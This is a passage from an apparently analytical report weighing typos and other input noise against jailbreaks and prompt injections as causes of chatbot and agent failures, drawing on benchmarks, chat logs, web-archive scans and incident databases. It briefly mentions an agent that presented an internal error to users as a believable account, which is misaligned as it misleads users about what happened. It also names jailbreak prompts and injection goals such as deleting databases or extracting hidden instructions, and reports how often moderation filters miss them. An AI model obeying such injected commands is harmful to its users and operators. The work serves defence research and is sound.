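More recent models have done much better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. These figures may not come from the same test as those for Opus 4.5, so the size of the improvement since then is uncertain.

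No attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it would face, that result would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3%. Real attackers also design new attacks after a model's release, which a fixed set of scenarios can't represent.

Not all companies report how an attacker's success rate changes with repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave success rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta gave no figures for repeated attempts. A limited search found no such figures for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

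### Which outcomes depend on selection

The first attempt in these tests was already a deliberate attack, so the figures measure how much repeated attempts help an attacker, not how much worse an attack is than noise. Researchers could run a matching control by putting harmless stray text, such as a passage from a software manual, in the same web page or document and counting how often the agent did something wrong.

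Such a control would probably show a very large gap between random and crafted edits for specific harmful actions. A random typo can easily cause a wrong answer to a maths problem because many different answers are wrong. An attacker who wants an agent to send money to a particular account needs one exact result, which stray text is very unlikely to produce. Llama 3's results show a milder version of this difference, since random words changed many of its answers but hardly moved its average confidence in any one direction.

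The best estimate of how much more accuracy models lose to selected typos than to random ones is eight or nine points, from Gan and colleagues, who used four typos per question on small models that are now several generations old. Current models may lose less to both kinds of typo, but the gap between them would not necessarily be narrower. Testing this would require running a search for harmful typos against a current model, using the same number of random typos as a control, and counting the search's queries.

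## Measurements of noisy and hostile input in live traffic

In the experiments so far, researchers decided how many messages would contain typos or attacks. In a live system, the number depends on who uses it and, for agents, on the web pages and documents the agents read. Researchers have estimated this number from published chat logs, search queries and an archive of the web.

### The claim that over 40% of user inputs contain errors

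Researchers who study noise often repeat the figure that over 40% of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical errors. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), for example, cites it as a reason to test safety monitors on imperfect typing.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, had GPT-4 examine 500 user inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share. GPT-4 looked for typos, grammatical mistakes and content unrelated to the main question, and over 40% of the inputs had at least one of the three. A perfectly spelled question with a paragraph left over from another task would count. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the share with language errors in that sample, and the share with typos alone may be much lower.

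If the 500 inputs were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The choice of data and judge is a bigger problem. People may share conversations that are unusually funny or impressive, and GPT-4 may have counted dialect or informal style as a mistake.

The share of messages with an error also depends on their length. If people mistype one word in 200, a 100-word message has a 39% chance of containing at least one typo, but a ten-word message has only a 5% chance. Even if typos accounted for all of the 40%, most of the affected messages could have just one or two. Benchmark experiments often add far more, putting typos in 10% of words.

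Search queries are shorter. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that roughly 14% of health queries contain typos. If those queries averaged four words, about one word in 27 was misspelled. Health queries include drug and disease names that are hard to spell, so the rate may not apply to other searches or to chat.

A limited search found no typo rate for WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public logs of about a million conversations each. Researchers could calculate one, but they would need to use the raw text, because some studies remove messy messages before counting anything. ToxicChat, for example, removed "uninformative and noisy contents".

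Other kinds of noise are harder to count. Missing facts can be counted only by someone who knows what the user meant to say. Bean and colleagues could spot missing symptoms because their participants worked from written scenarios. Rewording has no natural rate, because a user's message has no original to compare it with.

### Jailbreak attempts in chat logs

Most of the public logs come from free chatbots that required no account. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The smaller *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled 10,166 opening messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open model, over two weeks in spring 2023.

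*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six datasets totaling 2.2 million conversations, including some from the hacker conference DEF CON. *ShareChat* (2025) covers conversations shared by users of five chatbot platforms. The table shows what each study counted.

| Data | What the researchers counted | Share |
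|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Opening messages that people labelled as jailbreaks | 1.75% |
| ToxicChat | Opening messages that people labelled as toxic | 7.1% |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations in which the user's text passed a toxicity threshold | 5.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with any message flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 5.4% |
| ShareChat | Conversations with toxic text from the user | 6.8% to 9.7%, depending on the detector |
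| WildChat | User messages flagged by at least one of two detectors | 10.5% |

Only the 1.75% is a count of attacks. Creo and colleagues label their 5.0% as jailbreaks regardless of intent, which they consider too hard to measure in real logs. Toxic messages are often direct requests for forbidden material, such as an erotic story, rather than crafted attacks. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual.

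Toxicity detectors also miss jailbreaks, which often contain harmless-looking text. OpenAI's tool caught only 10.5% of the human-labelled jailbreaks in ToxicChat's test data. A jailbreak count based on such a tool can therefore include blunt requests that aren't jailbreaks and leave out disguised requests that are.

ToxicChat's 1.75% is the best of these estimates, but it is incomplete. To save work, Lin and colleagues treated messages with very low toxicity scores as harmless and labelled the rest by hand. In a trial, this shortcut missed one of 48 toxic messages, but it could miss a larger share of politely worded jailbreaks. The study also did not cover jailbreak attempts that began later in a conversation.

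*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used a narrower test. It took single-message conversations that OpenAI's tool had flagged and kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a small model with light safety training. This left 7,873 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, or 0.8% of its million conversations. The true share of attempts could be higher, because the method drops failed attacks and longer conversations, or lower, because some direct requests may have passed the test.

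### Who uses research chatbots

The rate of suspicious messages varied widely between models on the same website. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if OpenAI's tool flagged anything the user wrote. By that measure, attempts made up 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5, 5.0% with GPT-4 and 22.8% with Vicuna-33B. Some users may have chosen Vicuna-33B because it refused less. An average for the whole site is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for a bank's or a shop's assistant.

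Free research chatbots probably attract more people who want to test a model's limits. The LMSYS site invited visitors to compare models side by side and published rankings to keep them interested. According to *JailbreakHunter* (2024), jailbreak attempts are typically more common on public platforms than on commercial ones because public platforms offer anonymity. A customer logged in to a shop's website is easier to identify and so has more to lose.

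Skilled attackers, however, have good reason to avoid these sites. WildChat's users had to agree that the researchers could publish their conversations, and publication would expose any new attack. Casual jailbreakers probably make up a larger share of users in these logs than on commercial services, and skilled attackers a smaller one.

Automated traffic distorts the counts further. When Zheng and colleagues grouped 100,000 English conversations by topic, at least two of the 20 groups contained many near-identical messages that may have come from scripts. One person with a script can add thousands of attacks to a log, or thousands of harmless messages that make attacks look rarer.

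### Attempts per message and per attacker

A count of hostile messages can also be a misleading measure of how many people are attacking. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven well-known jailbreak prompts, many of them exact copies of text circulating online. They estimated the number of users from IP addresses and counted a jailbreak as successful if a toxicity detector flagged the reply. The table shows the three most frequent prompts.

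| Jailbreak prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.8% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.8% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.3% |

Narotica appeared in more messages than any other attack, but two and a half times as many people tried Do Anything Now. Some of the difference may come from people reusing a prompt that worked, although NsfwGPT succeeded more often than Narotica and each of its users tried it far fewer times on average.

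The seven prompts appeared 9,845 times. If each use was in a separate conversation, they occurred in about 0.9% of WildChat's conversations. They came from at most 1,297 of its 204,736 addresses, or 0.6%, since some users may have tried several prompts. Blocking the 211 Narotica users would have removed 40% of the recorded uses. These are minimum figures for jailbreaking as a whole because they exclude all other jailbreak prompts. An internet address is also only a rough substitute for a person.

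Jailbreak sharing is similarly uneven. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found 803 accounts that had posted jailbreak prompts on websites and in online communities, 632 of which had posted only once. Another 28 had posted over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. One such prompt can appear in thousands of other people's messages, so far fewer people may devise attacks than use them.

The share of hostile messages helps determine how much text a company's filter must handle. The number of attackers matters more for deciding whether to block accounts and for judging whether a sudden rise in attacks comes from many people or one persistent person.

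### Prompt injections planted on web pages

Chat logs do not show what agents encounter when they read the web. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reported a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. The researchers looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Google's Gemini model to judge the purpose of the text, and checked the results by hand. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

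The remaining text included harmless pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. Google also found malicious attempts to steal data or destroy files. Detections in this category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google does not give the number of malicious pages behind this increase, so the 32% rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't state whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot, and a larger archive would contain more injections even if they had become no more common. Google reports many pranks and attributes most of the injections to individual site authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking, but it doesn't give a number for the pranks and tests.

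In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses searched.

The pages belonged to only 285 sites. A site owner can affect thousands of pages at once by adding an injection to the HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with every page. Page counts can therefore exaggerate the number of people planting injections, much as message counts do with jailbreaks. Site operators had introduced 81% of the injections, and visitors' comments and posts accounted for less than 2%.

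Khodayari and colleagues then added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They grouped these by apparent purpose, and some belonged to more than one group:

- 8,469 tried to make the model produce junk, such as a list of random numbers.
- 4,093 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted material.
- 3,096 tried to reveal whether a visitor was an AI.
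- 1,521 tried to promote a product, source or person.
- 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database.
- 13 tried to obtain secrets or the model's hidden instructions.

At most 170 of the injections, about 1%, therefore contained commands or sought confidential information. There is no separate group for pranks, and an instruction to print random numbers could be a joke, a test or a defence against copying, so the share of harmless pranks is unknown.

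A planted injection also causes harm only if an agent visits the page, its software passes the hidden text to the model, the model follows the instruction, and the agent has the access needed to do damage. Many programs may not pass headers or comments to the model. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the injection up to 8% of the time when they received plain text. Rates were between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the structure of the page.

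If an agent read pages at random from the archive and followed 1% of the injections it met, it would obey about eight per 100 million pages. Most of those would produce an odd summary and no recorded harm. But real agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can place text where a particular agent is likely to find it. Both searches also missed injections that used unfamiliar wording or appeared in private documents or emails, and according to Google's post, Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

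### The ratio of noisy to hostile messages

Noisy messages very probably outnumber jailbreaks in ordinary chat. Dividing the 40% of ShareGPT inputs that contained noise by the 1.75% of ToxicChat messages that were jailbreaks gives roughly 23 noisy messages for every jailbreak. Using the 14% typo rate for health searches instead of the ShareGPT figure gives a ratio of about eight to one. Even 14% is higher than the 10.5% of WildChat messages that at least one detector flagged as toxic.

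The ratio in deployed systems could fall outside the range of eight to 23. Those figures combine different services, dates and definitions, and the 40% includes correctly spelled messages with unrelated content. A shop whose customers log in may receive far fewer jailbreaks than a free chatbot, which would bring the ratio closer to the 100 to one in the invented shop example. An agent that reads email from strangers could have a much lower ratio.

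The literature lacks an estimate of how much of a commercial service's ordinary traffic is hostile, judged by intent rather than toxicity, and how much of the same sample contains typos or other noise. Researchers could start by labelling a few thousand WildChat messages for hostile intent and noise, but the result would only describe people using a free, anonymous chatbot in 2023 and 2024.

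## Incident records and the causes they assign

Noisy messages probably outnumber hostile ones in ordinary chat, but most messages of either kind do no harm. Incident records start from the cases where harm occurred. Journalists, engineers, security researchers and members of the public have reported thousands of AI system failures, and several groups have sorted the reports by type or cause.

Much of the apparent disagreement about the role of attacks in language-model failures comes from differences in what each group counted. Deliberate abuse accounts for 15% of the failures in one collection, while about half of the incidents in another are tagged "intentional". Security practitioners voted prompt injection the most serious risk to language-model applications, but it fell outside the top ten when OWASP ranked the risks by recorded incidents.

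### RealHarm

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 68 conversations in which chatbots and other text systems in public use failed. The researchers selected them after reviewing over 700 incidents from news sites, social media and the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms. Each case had to be supported by credible evidence, have all or much of the exact conversation publicly available, and be one that could harm the organisation running the system. The researchers excluded failures that appeared only in research.

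The paper attributes 76% of the failures to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical flaws. It gives no case numbers for these causes, but its figures for types of harm indicate the total. Damage to reputation was the main harm in 87% of cases, legal liability in just over 10%, and financial loss in only two cases. Those two cases must therefore be about 3% of the total, which fits the 68 conversations and rules out the 700 incidents. Out of 68, the three causes correspond to 52, 10 and 6 conversations.

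The 68 incidents are not a random sample of chatbot failures, and the selection could bias the share of abuse in either direction. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could lie anywhere between about 8% and 25%. Someone who tricks a company's chatbot into swearing has a good reason to post the screenshot, while a thief who extracts customer data has no such reason, and the company may keep quiet too. The rules also required an exchange between a human user and a chatbot, so few cases of an agent reading instructions planted in a web page would qualify.

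Le Jeune and colleagues use "model flaws" to mean inherent limitations of language models, as opposed to faulty implementation or malicious attacks. They have no category for unusual input. If a customer misspelled a product name and the assistant invented a warranty for it, they would count the invention as a model flaw, and their statistics would not include the misspelling.

Many model flaws appear even when the input has no misspellings. When someone asked Meta's BlenderBot "Who is a terrorist?", it named a Dutch politician. The question was short and correctly spelled, so noise can't explain the answer. The cause is less clear in other transcripts. When someone asked Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot, whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied "it was made up". The published exchange contains only the question and the reply, so a reader can't tell whether earlier messages from hostile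 users had influenced Tay.

The 68 conversations are public, so anyone could count the typos in them. To test whether a typo contributed to the failure, someone would have to send a corrected message to the same system. The operators patched the system after 19% of the incidents and shut it down after 12%, so the version that failed is gone in at least 21 cases.

Le Jeune and colleagues also conclude that attacks such as prompt injection, though less frequent, can do disproportionately severe harm. The conclusion rests partly on a category called operational disruption, in which a user actively makes the system break its guidelines. It accounts for about 10% of the incidents, or roughly seven conversations. An equally common category, interaction disconnect, covers replies that don't fit the conversation, including failures to recognise what the user wants, so it is the RealHarm category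 closest to input noise. Interaction disconnect incidents typically had low impact, and more of the operational disruption incidents had medium or high impact.

The paper's scale of impact depends heavily on publicity. An incident rates as high if it leads to bad coverage in major international media, a large fall in the share price, or a forced shutdown or urgent change. A prank that goes viral can therefore rate higher than a wrong medical answer that got no press coverage. The largest loss in the paper involved no attack. Google's Bard gave a wrong fact in a promotional video, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of its parent company. The claim about severity is plausible but weakly supported, because it rests on few cases and on this scale.

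### What moderation software would have caught

Le Jeune and colleagues next tested whether existing safeguards would have caught the 68 failures. They ran the conversations through ten moderation systems, which flag harmful or hostile text, and also used a product's prompt injection detector if it had one. As a control, they used the same conversations with the chatbot's replies corrected. They also instructed three general language models to act as moderators. The table shows a selection of the results.

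| System | Harmful conversations flagged, of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

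The last column gives the percentage of corrected, harmless conversations that each program flagged. The paper's false-positive rates instead divide false alarms by all alarms, so the published rate for LLM Guard is 40%, although it flagged more than half of the harmless conversations. Lakera flagged almost as many corrected conversations as harmful ones, so its alarms are little help in telling the two apart.

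The general models had an advantage in this test because their instructions listed RealHarm's own hazard categories, while most of the other products looked for hazards their makers had chosen. GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected replies, which people then edited. Its result is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a company's real traffic.

A perfect attack detector with no other function would have flagged only the conversations that involved abuse, about ten of the 68 by the paper's count of causes. Most of the others contain nothing hostile. If an assistant invents a refund policy, a filter needs access to the real policy to detect the error. Le Jeune and colleagues cite this lack of reliable information as one reason for the low detection rates.

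Giskard, the company behind RealHarm, sells testing for AI systems, so it gains if customers decide that filters are not enough. But other researchers can download the conversations and repeat the test, so Giskard's commercial interest is not a reason to dismiss the low scores of the simplest filters.

### Why half of recorded incidents are "intentional"

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses the AI Incident Database, as RealHarm does, but applies none of RealHarm's selection rules. A language model sorts every report, including those about images and video, and tags about half of the incidents as intentional. The model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the difference between that share and RealHarm's 15%.

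The main reason is that the tag covers people who use AI to harm others. The most common purpose of the systems in the tracker is making deepfake videos. The tracker's largest risk group is "malicious actors", and the vast majority of incidents in that group are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

A scammer who uses a video program to imitate a company's director intends harm, but has attacked the program only if they used a crafted prompt to get around a refusal. News reports about such scams seldom include the prompt. Attacks on AI systems could therefore be a small part of the half of incidents classed as intentional, but MIT's summary gives no separate figure for them.

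The unintentional half is no better as an estimate of input noise, because it can include any system that failed without anyone meaning harm, whatever its input looked like.

### OWASP's vote and its incident data

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten most serious security risks for language-model applications on August 3, 2026. Earlier editions relied on security practitioners' judgment. For this one, OWASP also analysed 7,714 incidents, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the security company ReversingLabs that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of the 7,714 records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort.

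The vote still carries three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they did not want a single noisy year of data to override the practitioners' judgment. The vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, though it was near the top in the incident data. In the final list, prompt injection is first and misinformation seventh.

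Prompt injection's first place depends heavily on the vote and is not evidence that it causes the most incidents. If OWASP had averaged the ranks with its 75/25 weights, a risk ranked first in the vote and eleventh in the data would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk ranked second in both would score 2 and finish ahead of it. Yet disclosure of sensitive information, on which the vote and data fully agree according to the Invicti post, finished behind prompt injection. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, in which case a wide lead in the vote could keep prompt injection first.

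Voters who defend systems for a living are likely to think of attackers first. An OWASP release lists security companies among the project's sponsors, and some of them sell protection for AI agents. Neither makes the vote wrong, and practitioners may know of incidents their employers never published. But one contributor, Advait Patel, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the data reflects what has caused harm. The data is more relevant for comparing actual failures.

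OWASP's categories describe the weakness or the result more often than the cause, so the incident data can't be divided into noise and attacks. Unbounded consumption, in which a system uses far too much computing power, can result from an attack or from an agent stuck in a loop. Misinformation covers false or unsupported output that looks credible, and its causes include invented facts, biased data and ambiguous prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). An ambiguous prompt may well be natural input noise, but there is no published breakdown by cause.

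The category of prompt injection also includes input with no malicious intent. Under OWASP's definition, as Infosecurity Magazine gives it, the input may come from a legitimate user or an attacker, as long as it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The software manual that Willison's retrieval system fetched by accident would qualify. People rarely file typos in vulnerability databases, but a literal reading of the definition would also include a typo that made an assistant skip a step.

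### Testing the defence effect

OWASP argues in its report that the count for prompt injection is low because companies work so hard to stop it that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

This explanation is reasonable, but others are possible. The number of recorded incidents depends on how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed, and how many of those successes get recorded. The invented figures below show three histories that produce the same count.

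| | Strong defence | Few attempts | Poor recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that succeed | 0.01% | 10% | 10% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share recorded | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Incidents on record | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A low number of recorded attacks could result from strong defences, few attempts or poor recording. Companies could tell these explanations apart with data from their own systems. If defences were strong, their filters would log huge numbers of blocked attempts, and similar companies with weak protection would suffer far more successful attacks. If attackers were making few attempts, weakly protected companies would also have few incidents. If recording were poor, inspectors checking randomly chosen logs would find successful attacks missing from every database. A list of published incidents can't settle the question,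 because it leaves out blocked attempts and companies where nothing happened.

The evidence on how often people attempt attacks is mixed. Khodayari and colleagues found at most 170 injections on the open web that contained commands or sought confidential information, which suggests that few people attempt them there. But a web archive would not include injections in private emails, and jailbreak attempts are fairly common on public chatbots.

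Defences make attacks less likely to succeed. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, added safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter. If attacks would otherwise be a leading cause of incidents, a reduction of that size could not by itself hide that. Training is also a defence, and the newer models' much better results in such tests suggest that it has become more effective.

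Wilson's account only partly fits the defence effect. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the low count would have to come from protection other than the models' own defences. Limits on what an agent can do, for example, can stop the damage even when an injection fools the model.

Direct evidence also points to poor recording. In an earlier interview carried by Malware News, Wilson said that the descriptions in the CVE system, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, were badly suited to the risks of language models. The catalogue is designed for flaws in particular products, so it has no obvious place for a sentence that makes many different models fail.

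Successful injections may also be counted under other categories. According to Respan (2026), a company that tests AI agents, OWASP's excessive agency category covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave. A classifier could reasonably put a case there if a planted instruction made an agent delete files, or under disclosure of sensitive information if it made the agent reveal a password. Both categories ranked in the top three. If the classifiers gave each incident only one label, injection could be a common first step and still have a low count.

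The defence effect is hard to apply to one risk alone. Developers also work hard to reduce false answers, yet misinformation ranks near the top of the incident data. Spelling correctors and training on messy text defend against noise, so good defences could equally explain a low count of typo incidents. To use the argument fairly, OWASP would need to measure the defences against each risk independently of the incident count.

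Strong defence is therefore still a plausible part of the explanation, but the published evidence does not show how much it explains. This matters most to a company deciding whether to cut its protection. In the first column of the table, successful attacks would rise from 100 to 100,000 if the success rate rose to 10%. Blocked attacks do not count, however, when comparing which cause produces more failures today.

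### Engineering records

Engineers keep a different type of record, which covers crashes, delays and faulty software as well as harmful output. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers.

The inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it, was the main cause of 94 incidents. Most of these were timeouts or shortages of memory and processing power. Another 31 came from infrastructure such as faulty machines, 25 from model configuration and six from operations such as alerts and traffic routing. About six of the engine failures are listed under "input fetch", a name that suggests trouble retrieving an input rather than understanding it. The list of causes has no item for malformed or truncated user text, or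 for attacks.

Customers' requests contributed to the incident in one of the paper's case studies. A burst of traffic with unusually high sampling parameters, the settings that control how a model generates its answers, overwhelmed the service. Ranganathan and colleagues do not suggest that anyone did this on purpose. Because the trouble came from the load and the settings, the case is not evidence about the effect of misspelled or missing words.

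Noise would almost certainly be missing from these incidents because of how the service detects problems. All 156 incidents involved an error code from the server, but when a model misreads a misspelled question and returns a fluent wrong answer, the server reports success. Ranganathan and colleagues also calculate the service's reliability from valid requests only and leave out problems on the customer's side. Their study is good evidence about outages, but it could not have found the failures that typos usually cause.

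Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied people who run open models on their own machines. They started with 5,302 reports on the official GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. A keyword search and two rounds of manual review left 705 confirmed failures.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Environment and infrastructure | 320 |
| User configuration and usage | 181 |
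| Software defects | 101 |
| Data and input | 83 |
| Unknown | 20 |

None of the 83 failures in the "data and input" row came from noisy input. Of these, 66 involved numerical problems, mostly from quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. The other 17 came from corrupted files, such as damaged model weights.

Some of the software defects are a closer match for natural input noise. In 51 of the 705 failures, the fault was in the code that prepares text for the model or processes its output. Most of these faults involved control tokens, the special markers that show where a message begins or ends and who wrote it. Others damaged the text while splitting it into tokens. The user may have typed a clear message, but the model received something else, which counts as natural input noise. Such noise accounts for at most 7% of the failures, since some of the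 51 faults affected only output.

Of these 51 bugs, 41 led to incorrect behaviour such as garbled text, and ten crashed the program. Unlike a typo, one faulty template can damage every message that passes through it.

The 7% figure does not apply to a company's finished product. People post on these pages while trying to get a model running, and 61% of their reports concern crashes. A user whose model misunderstands a typo would probably fix the typo and try again rather than report it. Yu and colleagues also excluded general questions about usage, and their list of causes has no category for attacks.

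Post-mortems, which engineers write after a failure, can describe causes in more detail. The operators of one personal-assistant agent wrote 22 of them over eight weeks in 2026. They sorted the causes into five classes: platform quirks, mistaken design assumptions, lost error messages, chains of invented information, and missed maintenance or monitoring. None of these classes is specific to malformed user text, though a wrong assumption about input could count as a mistaken design assumption.

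In some of these incidents, the agent presented an internal error to the user as a believable account. Although the system had over 4,000 automated tests at the time, people caught about 70% of the silent failures by looking at what the user saw, not through tests or audits. These records cover only one agent, so they can't establish a failure rate for others, but they show how a wrong answer can get past heavy monitoring if it reads well.

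### Why input noise is missing

No collection described here has a category for typos, lost text or rewording as a cause of failure. The "model flaw" category can't be used instead, because it also covers wrong answers to clear questions, which may make up most of its cases.

A failure caused by noise has to pass several stages before it enters a record. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant about returning a "chrager", and the assistant gives the returns policy for a chair. The customer first has to notice that the policy is wrong. Potts and Sudhof found that only 12% of failed conversations contained a visible sign of failure. A customer who does notice will probably ask again instead of reporting it. For the case to be recorded, the customer would have to think it worth reporting, and a journalist or database editor would have to agree. Whoever classified the report would then have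 to consider the misspelling as a cause.

An attack is probably much more likely to be recorded than a typo that causes the same amount of harm. The attacker knows what happened and may publish it for fun or credit, security researchers have databases for it, and classifiers have a label for it. Many attacks are still missing from the records because the attackers stay silent.

Most reported chatbot failures seem to occur without an attack. Abuse accounts for only about ten of RealHarm's 68 conversations, and prompt injection is an uncommon label in OWASP's data. The two sources may overlap, and both depend on what people chose to report.

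Whether noise causes more failures than attacks is still an open question. In RealHarm, noise would outnumber attacks only if it were the deciding cause in at least 11 of the 58 conversations without abuse (19%). Reading those 58 conversations could quickly rule this out if fewer than 11 had noisy input. A higher count would be much less conclusive, because a message can contain a typo that didn't affect the answer.

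## Tests of whether defences carry over

A company has to choose its defences before anyone knows whether noise or attacks cause more of its assistant's failures. If one defence worked against both, the company wouldn't need to know this first. To show that a defence does, researchers would have to test it on ordinary messy messages and against an attacker who knows how it works. Few have run both tests. Researchers who build defences against noise usually don't test them against an attacker, while those working on attacks usually include only clean stimuli when they test harmless prompts.

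### Correcting the spelling

The most direct defence against typos is a program that corrects a message before the model reads it. In Belinkov and Bisk's translation tests, Google's spelling checker recovered only about a third of the score lost to real spelling mistakes. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) reports that a checker also takes extra computing time and often flags specialist words such as "agentic". A shop's product names would cause the same problem. If the checker changes one of them to an ordinary word, the message the model receives no longer shows any sign of an error.

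Spelling correction may also undo attacks that depend on a few well-chosen misspellings, especially if it runs before the attack filter as well as before the model. It does nothing about attacks that contain no misspellings, such as the inserted commands that worked far better against Jev than changed letters did.

### Making a model less sensitive to layout

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared five methods on eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten layouts. The table shows how often three of the methods reduced the spread by a statistically significant amount, compared with a prompt containing two worked examples.

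| Method | How it works | Models with a smaller spread |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each answer's average score over a batch of questions | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensembles | Averages the answer probabilities over several layouts | 4 of 8 |
| Training on varied layouts | Trains the model on the same examples in several layouts | 1 of 8 |

Training on varied layouts raised accuracy considerably, but left the spread about the same on six models and increased it on one. Training on noise therefore doesn't guarantee robustness even to the same kind of noise.

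A layout can make a model favour one option, say A, on every question, which raises A's average score. Batch calibration removes this bias by subtracting the average, but it assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the questions, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's. The imbalance is more extreme for a filter that detects hostile messages, since nearly all messages are harmless, so batch calibration would probably cause more false alarms. The correction for each message also depends on the rest of the batch, so somebody who sends many messages could influence it.

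Larger models started with a smaller spread. Across ten tasks, a majority vote over several layouts reduced GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8. On some tasks the original spread was 8 to 10 points, so the vote can be worth running the model once per layout.

Seleznyov and colleagues did not test any of these defences against an attacker. Voting across layouts might stop an attack that works in only one of them, but a hostile command in plain prose would appear in every layout and could change the model's answer in all of them.

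### Restricting the answer

Another approach limits what the model can write instead of changing the input. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised every token outside an allowed list, such as the letters of the answer options. They then summed the adjusted scores over several generation steps and chose the token with the highest total.

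The noise was mostly irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:". It cut Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning from 62.1% to 34.3%. The constraint, together with a prompt that listed the permitted answers, raised accuracy to 56.1%, recovering 78% of the loss, but the prompt change alone had little effect.

The fixes probably corrected mainly the format of the answers. With noise, the small model Gemma 3 1B scored 0% on MMLU, far below random guessing, and 39.0% with both fixes. The method also needs a list of acceptable answers, so it can't help an assistant that has to write a paragraph.

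Yao and colleagues did not include an attacker either. Limiting a system's output to a letter rules out some attacks, such as getting it to write a phishing email, but doesn't protect the choice of letter. Jev also returns choices and ratings instead of text, and inserted commands still changed nearly all of its correct decisions.

### Trying each defence on the other problem

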